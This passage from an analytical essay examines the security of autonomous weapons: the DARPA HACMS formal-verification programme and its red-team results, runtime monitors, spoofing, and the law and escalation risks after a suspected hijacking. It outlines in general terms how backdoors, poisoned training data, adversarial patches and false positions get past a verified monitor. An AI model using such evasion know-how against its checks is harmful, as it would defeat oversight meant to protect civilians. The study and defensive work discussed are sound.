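Not every bug is useful to an attacker, who has to get data to the faulty code to exploit it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites an IBM report that public exploits existed for more than 42 per cent of about 8,000 vulnerabilities reported in 2012. Such counts of vulnerabilities don't include bugs that nobody can exploit.

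Suppose that a weapon's software has a million lines with one bug in every 1,000, and that an attacker could exploit 5 per cent of the bugs his data can reach. If his data can reach the whole program, he has 50 exploitable bugs. If it can reach only 10,000 lines, and those lines are securely isolated from the rest, he has 0.5 on average. Doubling the amount of code that his data can't reach doesn't change this number. But he can always reach the code that processes camera images, because he can alter the scene in front of the camera.

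Many of the weaknesses that GAO's testers found in American weapons, such as default passwords, had little to do with complexity. Those results support Klincewicz's pessimism about military security, but not his view that complexity is the cause.

### The HACMS programme

Klincewicz writes that attackers can break into any computer system. The best evidence against this comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that began in 2012. It used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification. Unlike testing, which tries one input at a time, such a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. The researchers worked first on a hobby quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 metres long that can fly itself or carry pilots.

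Both aircraft used seL4, a microkernel, on the computer that communicates with the ground. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program can use. Under seL4, a program can reach an object only if it holds a capability, a token that names the object and the permitted uses. The developers proved that the kernel's 10,000 lines of code match their specification. They also proved that, in a suitably configured system, no program can gain rights beyond the access policy, or read or change another program's data without permission. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the proofs don't cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. For one type of processor, a further proof showed that the binary matched the source code, which guards against a compiler like Thompson's.

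The team then put the camera software and an ordinary Linux system into a closed partition on top of seL4. As Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, the team rewrote all of the quadcopter's flight-control software and critical parts of the helicopter's in Ivory, a programming language that prevents errors such as buffer overflows. The researchers also proved that the quadcopter ignores every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

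Professional testers attacked both aircraft before and after these changes. They had the source code and design documents each time.

| Stage | Additional access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Radio | Testers took control in flight |
| Original Little Bird | – | Testers compromised it within an hour |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, after 16 months | Radio, for six weeks | No break-in |
| Both aircraft, second phase | Administrator rights in the Linux partition | Testers disabled the vision software but couldn't leave the partition |
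| Little Bird in flight, 2017 | Malicious USB device and camera software | Some subsystems compromised, flight unaffected |

In one attack during the 2017 test, the testers plugged a device into a USB socket that normally holds a drive for recording flight data. A virus on the device tried to spread through the communication computer and disable the camera. In the other attack, malicious camera software, of the kind a corrupt supplier might plant, tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions a safety pilot who never touched the controls, while DARPA's *HACMS* says two test pilots were on board and noticed no difference from the original software.

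The testers' final report called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack". In August 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, reported that the hackers failed.

### How far the HACMS result reaches

The Little Bird still contained a Linux system that its developers expected to have vulnerabilities, but the testers couldn't hijack the helicopter. This is strong evidence that a complex aircraft doesn't have to be easy to hijack, as long as the complex parts can't reach the controls. It also weakens the supposed conflict in the Pentagon's directive, since the engineers added protection without making the helicopter fly worse.

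The proofs assumed that the hardware was correct, so they did not cover hardware Trojans. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, and they see no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over that user's identity. They could not guarantee that commands would arrive if an enemy jammed the radio link.

No one proved that the Little Bird helicopter as a whole was secure. Its flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such proofs, and the team accepted this because the communication computer shielded it from the outside world. The complete chain of seL4 proofs applied only to ARMv7 processors, but the helicopter's original communication computer had an x86 processor. If the upgraded helicopter kept an x86 processor, its kernel didn't have the full proof.

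Assumptions like these can contain undetected mistakes. Fisher and colleagues describe CompCert, a compiler that its developers had proved correct. In 2011, researchers who tested compilers with random programs found bugs in CompCert too, but only in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the description of the hardware. They found none in the verified part after six years of computing time.

Proofs also take a lot of work. The proof of the seL4 kernel is about 480,000 lines long and took 11 person-years, compared with two for designing and writing the kernel. At the same rate per line of kernel code, verifying a program of a million lines would take 1,100 person-years. Fisher and colleagues doubt that all software will ever be verified to this level, and argue that engineers should concentrate on verifying the parts that protect the rest.

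The more serious limitation is that the Little Bird only flew routes in these tests and didn't select targets. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that the method brings diminishing returns when the desired property depends on too many trusted components, or on ones that are too large. Whether a weapon attacks lawfully depends largely on its perception software, which may be its largest component. The HACMS approach can isolate a camera that only films the landscape, but a munition has to act on the data from its camera.

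Engineers have continued to use the method. DARPA says it has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports a first integration of seL4 with air-vehicle mission software that includes autonomous behaviours.

### How a small monitor can limit a large controller

Engineers can limit what a large program does even if they haven't verified it. In the last phase of HACMS, the project's engineers gave both aircraft a geofence, a small program that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a defined area. The geofence works whether an attack or an ordinary bug is sending the aircraft out of the area.

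Suppose that a million lines of unverified software steer the munition, and a monitor of a few hundred lines sits between that software and the fins. The monitor normally passes each steering command on. When the munition gets too close to the edge of the permitted area, the monitor ignores the commands and makes it turn back. A munition at speed *v* that can accelerate sideways at *a* turns in a circle of radius *v*²/*a*. If it is flying straight at the boundary and takes a time *t* to respond, the monitor has to intervene at a distance of

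*vt* + *v*²/*a* + *e*

where *e* is the largest possible error in the position estimate. At 40 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared and a position error of 10 metres, the distance is 20 + 160 + 10 = 190 metres.

The proof must show that this turn always keeps the munition inside the area and that the monitor's code carries it out correctly. It doesn't need to describe the steering software, because the result holds for any command that software might give. But the steering software must be able to control the fins only through the monitor, and it must have no way to alter the monitor. seL4 can enforce this separation.

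If a counterfeit satellite signal shifts the position estimate by 400 metres, *e* is no longer 10 metres, and even a monitor that works correctly will let the munition leave the area. Designers could allow for a 400-metre error by intervening 580 metres from the boundary. In a circular area with a radius of 1 kilometre, the munition could then use only the inner 420 metres, or 18 per cent of the area. An independent position measurement would waste less of the area.

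*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) finds that monitors that check a drone's messages during flight are more accessible than full verification. But it also describes an attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and monitoring used alone.

### Why a proof doesn't identify the target

Arkin's governor is also a kind of monitor, since it blocks actions that other software proposes. Its rules are short enough that engineers could probably verify them, which suggests that some of the software in a rule-abiding weapon need not be complex and exposed. But the governor can only check the statements it receives, so if the perception software reports the baker's truck as an enemy vehicle, the governor applies its rules correctly to a false statement.

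Engineers could prove that the loitering munition dives only if its conditions on score, position and time are all met, but not that the object below is an army truck. That second proof would require an exact rule for telling every image of an army truck from every image of a civilian one, and engineers use a learned recogniser because they have no such rule. An attacker can use a printed patch, a backdoor or a false position to make the munition dive on the wrong object while still meeting every condition in the proof.

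The Little Bird has a related weakness. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), its camera can lock on to a place on the ground and calculate the coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that place. An attacker confined to the camera partition can therefore send false coordinates through a permitted channel. The communication computer checks the camera's data, but a check that rejects impossible coordinates may accept plausible false ones.

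### Cutting off communication

An army could also try to keep attackers out by giving the weapon no way to receive messages. Klincewicz grants that such a weapon would be "un-hackable, even if it is buggy". He objects that it would be hard to use when a battle changes and would therefore suit only predictable settings such as open desert or water. He also worries that nobody would be morally responsible if an isolated weapon killed innocent people even though everyone had followed the rules.

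His objection about usefulness is sound for a robot meant to replace an infantryman. But many missiles already fly without further instructions, and circumstances have less time to change during a munition's half-hour limit than during a vehicle's long patrol. Designers can also choose something between full communication and none, such as a munition that accepts only one radio message, an authenticated order to abort. The code that reads the message can be small enough to verify. An enemy who forges the order may benefit from stopping the attack, but he can't redirect the munition to the village.

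Klincewicz concedes too much with the word "un-hackable", because a munition without a radio still has a camera, which a decoy can deceive. He mentions in a note that autonomous weapons may need GPS, and that a weapon without it would need complex software to find its own position. A GPS receiver is a radio receiver, so a munition that uses one isn't fully isolated.

Isolation in flight also does not prevent attacks before launch. Fisher and colleagues point out that people periodically connect supposedly isolated systems, often with USB drives, to update their software. Malicious code can arrive that way, as Stuxnet could. A fault planted by a supplier needs no radio link if a date or a place triggers it, so cutting the link would only stop the crew from calling the munition back.

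### Weighing hijacked weapons against soldiers

Even if enemies sometimes hijack autonomous weapons, armies might cause less harm with them than with soldiers. Let *B* be the number of civilian deaths a year that rule-abiding weapons would prevent, *H* the number that a hijacking would cause, and *q* the chance of a hijacking in a year. The weapons do more harm than good if *qH* is greater than *B*. If they would prevent 50 civilian deaths a year and a hijacking would cause 1,000, the break-even chance is 5 per cent, rising to 25 per cent if a hijacking would cause 200.

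Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Klincewicz acknowledges in a note that he assumes hijacked weapons would be significantly worse than soldiers who break the rules, and that defending this quantitatively is beyond his paper. The benefit is just as uncertain, because Arkin assumes that machines will be able to identify targets accurately.

In his 2018 paper, Klincewicz accepts that there is too little data on autonomous weapons to calculate the risk, so he reasons from history. Nuclear weapons made the great powers avoid fighting each other directly, so they fought through proxies or against much weaker opponents. Weaker opponents look for small strikes with large political effects, and a hijacked weapon would give them a way to carry these out. They could turn it on civilians far from the front, or make its owner look guilty of a war crime. This explains why an enemy would want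 to hijack a weapon, but not how often such attacks would succeed or how many people they would kill.

Klincewicz also grants that ideologies and brainwashing can metaphorically "hack" soldiers. Soldiers can be deceived more directly too. In December 2001, American aircraft killed dozens of people in eastern Afghanistan when they attacked a convoy of tribal elders travelling to the inauguration of the country's new leader, Hamid Karzai. Survivors said a local rival had falsely told the Americans that the convoy carried al-Qaeda fighters, but US officials insisted the target was legitimate.

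He argues that even "hacked" soldiers can't match the lethality and publicity of hijacked machines. That is plausible when a whole class of weapons shares one vulnerability, because an enemy could use it against a thousand machines at once but would have to win over a thousand soldiers separately. Soldiers can also refuse an illegal order, but a false report can mislead many of them at once, and those who believe it have no reason to refuse.

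The comparison with remotely controlled weapons supports his argument less well. He cites militants in Iraq who recorded video from American Predator drones as evidence that autonomous weapons will be insecure. But people flew those drones by remote control, and the militants intercepted the video without taking over the aircraft. The HACMS testers did take over the original quadcopter. They connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew it themselves. This attack relied on a poorly protected control link, not on complex artificial intelligence. A munition that accepts no steering commands after launch isn't open to it.

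## Malfunction or attack: responsibility, law and escalation

Nobody can count hijacked weapons unless investigators can recognise a hijacking afterwards. If a munition destroys a civilian truck, the army that launched it will want to know whether a bug, an operator's mistake or an enemy caused the strike.

### Evidence after a wrongful strike

A loitering munition destroys much of the evidence when it detonates, because its computer is next to the warhead. Investigators may have to rely on the mission files on the crew's computer, any reports the munition sent by radio, other munitions from the same delivery, and recordings by other people nearby.

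| Suspected cause | Evidence for it | Why the evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | A spare munition makes the same mistake when engineers replay the flight | An enemy may have triggered the bug on purpose |
| Operator error | The mission file contains the wrong area | An intruder may have changed the file after the crew saved it |
| Spoofing | Other receivers nearby showed false positions at the same time | The signals may have come from the army's own transmitters |
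| Planted code | Other munitions contain a condition with no clear purpose | A programmer may have forgotten to remove a test function |
| Poisoned training data | The wrong labels all came from one worker | The worker may have been careless |

If the munition flew past a transmitter that protects a friendly base, somebody sent the false signal deliberately, but not to mislead this munition.

Recorded data can settle such questions when nobody suspects tampering. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. The US Navy's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked correctly and that the crew had misread its data under stress. After a suspected hack, investigators would first have to show that the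 recordings were genuine.

### What a log anomaly can prove

Suppose that attacks cause 5 per cent of wrongful strikes and malfunctions cause the rest, counting operator error as a malfunction. Investigators find an anomaly in the munition's log, such as a gap of several seconds in its navigation data. Suppose also that 60 per cent of attacks leave this anomaly, and that 5 per cent of malfunctions do. The probability of an attack is then

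(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.39

Of 2,000 wrongful strikes, 100 would be attacks and 1,900 would be malfunctions. The anomaly would appear in 60 of the attacks and 95 of the malfunctions, so 60 of the 155 strikes with the anomaly would be attacks. Finding the anomaly therefore raises the probability of an attack almost eightfold, from 5 to 39 per cent, but a malfunction is still more likely.

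An attacker who can edit the log may remove the trace. The table shows how this changes the result.

| Attacks that leave the anomaly (%) | Probability of attack if investigators find it (%) | Probability of attack if they don't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 39 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

If only 5 per cent of attacks leave the anomaly, it is equally common in attacks and malfunctions, so finding it doesn't change the probability of an attack. If attackers clean the logs so well that the share falls below 5 per cent, finding the anomaly makes an attack less likely. Investigators seldom know which row applies. If they assume the top row when log cleaning has reduced the share to 5 per cent, they will treat a log without the anomaly as good evidence against an attack, although the probability hasn't changed.

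The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 5 per cent. If attacks cause only 1 per cent of wrongful strikes, the same anomaly, which appears in 60 per cent of attacks, raises the probability of an attack to 11 per cent. In an area where the enemy is known to spoof satellite signals, a starting figure of 30 per cent may be more realistic, and the anomaly raises it to 84 per cent. Two governments that start from different figures can therefore read the same log and disagree in good faith about what happened.

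Evidence that the attacker can't reach is more valuable. Suppose a local bus company's satellite trackers recorded false positions in the minutes before the strike, and that such records exist for 50 per cent of attacks but 1 per cent of malfunctions. These records raise the probability of an attack from 5 to 72 per cent, even if the munition's log is worthless. If the log anomaly is reliable and independent of the bus records, together they raise the probability to 97 per cent.

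Investigators still have to find out who was responsible. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a spoofer in this area works for the enemy state rather than an armed group, the 72 per cent probability of an attack falls to 58 per cent for an attack by that state. Investigators also can't tell from the bus records whether the spoofer wanted to hit the village or only to save the trucks.

### The attacker's responsibility

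If the evidence does identify a spoofer, the case for holding him responsible for the baker's death has three premises:

1. The laws of war forbid making civilians the object of an attack.
2. Someone who redirects another army's weapon at civilians is attacking them.
3. The spoofer redirected the munition at the village.

The rule against attacking civilians is settled law, and the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 repeats it for autonomous weapons. The claim about redirected weapons is also persuasive. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, counts an operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, and that should hold even when the weapon belongs to someone else.

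The claim that the spoofer aimed at the village will often be the hardest to prove. If he only wanted to divert the munition from the depot, he did not choose the village as a target. He still had to take care to spare civilians, as an air-defence crew does when it shoots down a drone over a town. If he could just as easily have sent the munition over empty fields to the south, he has a poor excuse for sending it over houses.

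### The commander, the state and the supplier

The cyber-attacker's guilt doesn't clear the army that launched the munition. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. A commander who ignores this duty has done wrong even if an enemy later exploits that carelessness.

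According to the GGE on LAWS draft, states and individuals remain responsible at all times for "their decisions with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems), because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This applies to the whole life of the weapon, so it covers the decision to buy a munition with a receiver that is easy to spoof and the decision to launch it near a village. But if an attacker spoofs the receiver to redirect the munition, that decision is the attacker's, and the draft doesn't specify how to divide responsibility between the attacker and the army.

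A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Suppose one office knows that a munition has a weak receiver, another approves the munition, and a commander unaware of the problem launches it. No single person may have known enough to be blamed, but Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for the acts of its armed forces. If those acts broke the treaty's rules, the state may owe compensation.

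A supplier's employee who plants a fault is a saboteur and is responsible in much the same way as the spoofer. A supplier that is merely careless is harder to hold to account. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't. A company that concealed a known vulnerability could therefore lose this protection.

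American courts may still refuse to hear a claim about a wartime strike. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1992. Four years later, the US government agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. The baker's family might also have to depend on a political settlement.

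### When a known vulnerability makes deployment reckless

A person is reckless if he knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. In the case of the munition, the argument against the commander would run as follows:

1. He knew that the munition's receiver accepted counterfeit signals.
2. He knew that the enemy was probably transmitting such signals in the area.
3. He knew that a false position could bring the munition over the village.
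4. He had a safer way to achieve the same military purpose.
5. He launched the munition anyway.

Knowing about the vulnerability does not by itself make the launch unreasonable. GAO reported that Pentagon test teams had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons they tested, so a rule against using any weapon with a known vulnerability would prohibit most of an army's weapons. The same launch may be reasonable if the enemy has no transmitter or the nearest house is 50 kilometres away.

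Whether the risk of spoofing is acceptable often depends on the alternatives. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy is spoofing, and a 20 per cent chance that spoofing would send the munition into the village, the combined risk is 2 per cent. If the only other option is unguided artillery with a 10 per cent chance of hitting the village, the munition is the more careful choice. But if the commander could wait a day for a munition that checks its position against a map, and the trucks will still be there, a 2 per cent risk is hard to justify.

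To be held responsible, a commander must also have understood the risk. If the notice he received mentioned only "possible signal interference", and so was as vague as the Patriot warning of 1991, he might truthfully say that he had no idea the munition could end up over a village. The official who wrote the notice would be harder to excuse.

Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Even a commander who is not criminally liable may have broken the duty to take precautions.

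The GGE on LAWS draft would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. If the commander expects the enemy to be able to steer the munition, he can hardly claim to anticipate where it will strike. Because the clause refers to the circumstances, it can sensibly be read to take account of both the strength of the enemy's interference and the distance to the village. An overly strict reading would rule out any weapon that an enemy might conceivably deflect.

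### False pleas of hacking

A state that bombs a village deliberately or carelessly could claim that somebody hacked the weapon. The state usually holds the logs and the source code, so outsiders may be unable to check the claim.

The calculation for the log anomaly applies to such claims too. If guilty states plead hacking as often as states that were really hacked, outsiders learn nothing from the plea. It becomes informative only if a false plea is more harmful to the state making it than a true one. Claiming to have been hacked does a state some harm whether or not the claim is true, since it advertises a weakness to enemies and foreign customers. Withdrawing the weapon from service does more harm, and a state that knows its weapon is sound will be reluctant to do that in the middle of a war. Opening the logs to outside experts is also riskier for a state that is lying.

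Outsiders can struggle to check a state's explanation for an attack when that state holds the evidence. On 8 January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied this for three days, then blamed human error. In its final report, it said that an air-defence crew had failed to realign its radar after moving the unit. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but complained that Iran had not supported important parts of its account with evidence. Outsiders would have had the same problem if Iran's final explanation had blamed hacking.

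A true claim of hacking can also fail to persuade other governments. In May 2017 Qatar said that hackers had put remarks falsely attributed to its ruler on the website of its state news agency. Less than two weeks later, Saudi Arabia and three allies, including the United Arab Emirates, cut relations with Qatar. *The Washington Post* later reported that American intelligence officials believed the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. Governments that already wanted a quarrel had little reason to accept Qatar's explanation.

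Armies could make it harder to invent evidence after a strike. Before each launch, the crew's computer could calculate a hash of the mission file and the munition's software, and send this short code to a neutral body. The code would reveal nothing about the contents, but if the army later produced an altered file, its hash wouldn't match the original. The computer could do the same for radio reports during the flight. A matching hash would not show that the files were untampered with before the computer hashed them. Armies also may not want to reveal how many munitions they launch.

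Accepting hacking as a complete excuse would also reward armies for poor security and missing logs. A better arrangement would require the deploying state to compensate victims whatever the cause and leave it to recover the money from the attacker. Decisions about criminal guilt could wait for better evidence. No treaty on autonomous weapons currently requires this arrangement.

### Weapons review and the US directive

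Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

The article doesn't mention hacking. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary says that reviewers need not foresee every possible misuse of a weapon, since almost any weapon can be misused. A government might argue that an enemy's hijacking is a misuse of this kind. That argument would be reasonable for an unlikely attack by a corrupt chip designer, but not for satellite spoofing on a front where it happens every day, because spoofing is then part of the normal conditions in which the army expects to use the munition.

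Software may also change after approval. Vignard notes that a learning system may continue to develop as it interacts with its surroundings, so a review before deployment may no longer describe the weapon in use. An army that retrains its recogniser every month has a milder form of this problem. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for a new review if a modification has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. A retrained recogniser with a backdoor may show no such impact in tests, so the reviewers could approve it as a routine update.

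The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, deals with interference more directly. The version reissued in January 2023 requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Weapons must also have suitable protection against tampering and cyber-attack, and designers must minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks or let unauthorised people take control. These rules require the risk to be reduced, whereas Klincewicz found a promise of "un-hackable" weapons in the 2012 version.

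Senior officials normally have to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Some types are exempt, such as certain defensive weapons under human supervision, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, and it gives the baker's family no right to compensation. Its requirement for realistic tests depends on having enough testers, so the staff cuts that GAO described matter here.

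### The texts agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 2016 the states in these talks set up the group of experts that later wrote the draft, and Vignard reports that they also asked for further consideration of the risks that cyber operations pose to autonomous weapons. When she wrote in 2017, diplomats were discussing cyber operations in a separate UN group, with different experts and almost no contact between the two groups.

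The parties adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, other safeguards such as cyber-security against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons. The principles are not binding, and a state could comply with this one by considering the danger and then accepting it.

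The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had no clause on hacking or spoofing. Several of its measures would help against an attacker, such as confining a weapon to a defined area and ensuring that people can deactivate it in time. But the munition already has an area limit, and a false position defeats it. Another clause says that a weapon must not be able to change its own mission significantly without human intervention. This doesn't clearly cover an intruder who changes the mission, because the intruder is a human intervening. The draft also requires states to have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law, but it doesn't specify what evidence a weapon must preserve.

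The experts continued to revise the text in 2026. UNODA lists a draft final report from 7 July and a revised one from 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report by consensus. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the preparatory talks that followed. In it, the group's Dutch chair calls the result "monumental". Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group deleted important paragraphs. Russia's delegate welcomes the report but sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions.

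The Review Conference met in November 2026 and ended early on the 21st. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus, so a single country could block the proposal. As a compromise, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to make it binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

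Governments and campaigners disagree on how much this achieved. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (A News, 2026) reports that the expert group can now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), however, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A News also quotes the ICRC's reminder that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

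The new mandate is stronger than an agreement to keep talking because the group has to produce a text, but it does not yet change anything for hacked weapons. The two years would be enough time to add a duty to keep tamper-resistant logs, which states that oppose a ban might accept more readily than limits on the weapons themselves.

### Grounding a whole class of weapons

An unexplained strike can also deprive an army of weapons that work properly. Vignard imagines an enemy who turns an autonomous weapon against civilians or friendly troops. The army might then stop using that entire class of weapon while it investigates whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack. Trust in such weapons would suffer for a long time.

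Armed forces already ground whole fleets after accidents, even when they don't suspect an attack. The US military grounded all its V-22 Osprey aircraft in December 2023, a week after one crashed off Japan and killed eight people, and didn't let them fly again until March 2024. In a war, a three-month pause could decide a campaign.

Suppose an army launches 20 munitions a day and an investigation takes 30 days. Grounding the munitions for that time cancels 600 attacks, so an enemy who hijacks one munition gains far more than the one truck he saves. Now suppose the army keeps flying, and that an enemy who did hijack the munition could do it again on one flight in 20. If the probability that the incident was an attack is 39 per cent, the army should expect about 12 more hijackings in those 30 days. If the attacker has removed the log trace and the probability is still 5 per cent, it should expect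 1.5. The army may then decide to keep flying, which lets the enemy try the attack again.

An enemy that had hacked nothing could still claim to have caused a genuine malfunction, and the army would have to spend time disproving the claim. Iran gained publicity from its account of how it captured an RQ-170 drone, although outsiders could never confirm that account.

Armies can reduce the damage by running different software in different batches of munitions, so that a suspected fault grounds only part of the stock. Vignard points out that weapons with different software are harder to make work together. Armies can also restrict the munitions' use instead of grounding them, for example by keeping them away from villages until the investigation ends. Complete grounding isn't always safer for civilians, because the army may replace the munitions with less accurate artillery.

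### Escalation between states

A government that suspects an attack also has to decide whether to retaliate. If retaliating against an innocent state is ten times as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered, the government should retaliate only if it is more than about 91 per cent sure that the accused state was responsible. Neither the log anomaly nor the bus company's records are enough alone to justify that confidence, even before investigators allow for doubts about who sent the signals. A government that is less concerned about retaliating against an innocent state will accept a lower threshold, and one that already expects an attack will need less evidence to reach any threshold.

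The Atlantic Council denies that military AI creates new kinds of vulnerability. It argues that escalation depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether a weapon uses AI. Participants in its workshop considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a large swarm of AI-enabled drones. They preferred to respond with diplomatic action and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They rejected a nuclear explosion over NATO territory to disable the drones' electronics because it would be politically unacceptable.

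However, nobody would mistake a mass drone attack for a malfunction, so this ranking has little bearing on a single munition that hits a village. The Atlantic Council is closer to Vignard on that question, warning that the complexity of AI-enabled systems makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure, and that their speed increases the potential for misperception. Escalation depends less on whether the vulnerabilities are of a new kind than on whether investigators can explain an incident before leaders have to respond.

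RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, addresses this gap more directly by examining how attacks on military AI may affect attribution, trust, escalation and the credibility of a state's forces. It argues that most research on AI and strategic stability has concentrated on the benefits of systems that work and has largely neglected what happens when an enemy disrupts them. Credibility may suffer even without such an attack. If a state relies on autonomous weapons to deter an invasion, and its neighbour believes it can switch them off, the neighbour may invade even if that belief is false.

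Automatic responses would leave even less time to investigate. Vignard describes a possible "flash conflict", in which two military systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs have caused sudden stock-market crashes. An attacker could also start one deliberately. Vignard cites an allegation by Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, that an American programme called MonsterMind might be able to strike back automatically at the source of a cyber-attack. By routing the attack through computers in another country, an attacker could direct that retaliation at somebody else.

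A missile accident between two nuclear powers shows that a state may have to decide how to respond to a launch months before the official explanation is settled. On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. In August, more than five months after the launch, India changed its explanation to human error and dismissed three air force officers because an inquiry had found that they had not followed procedures.
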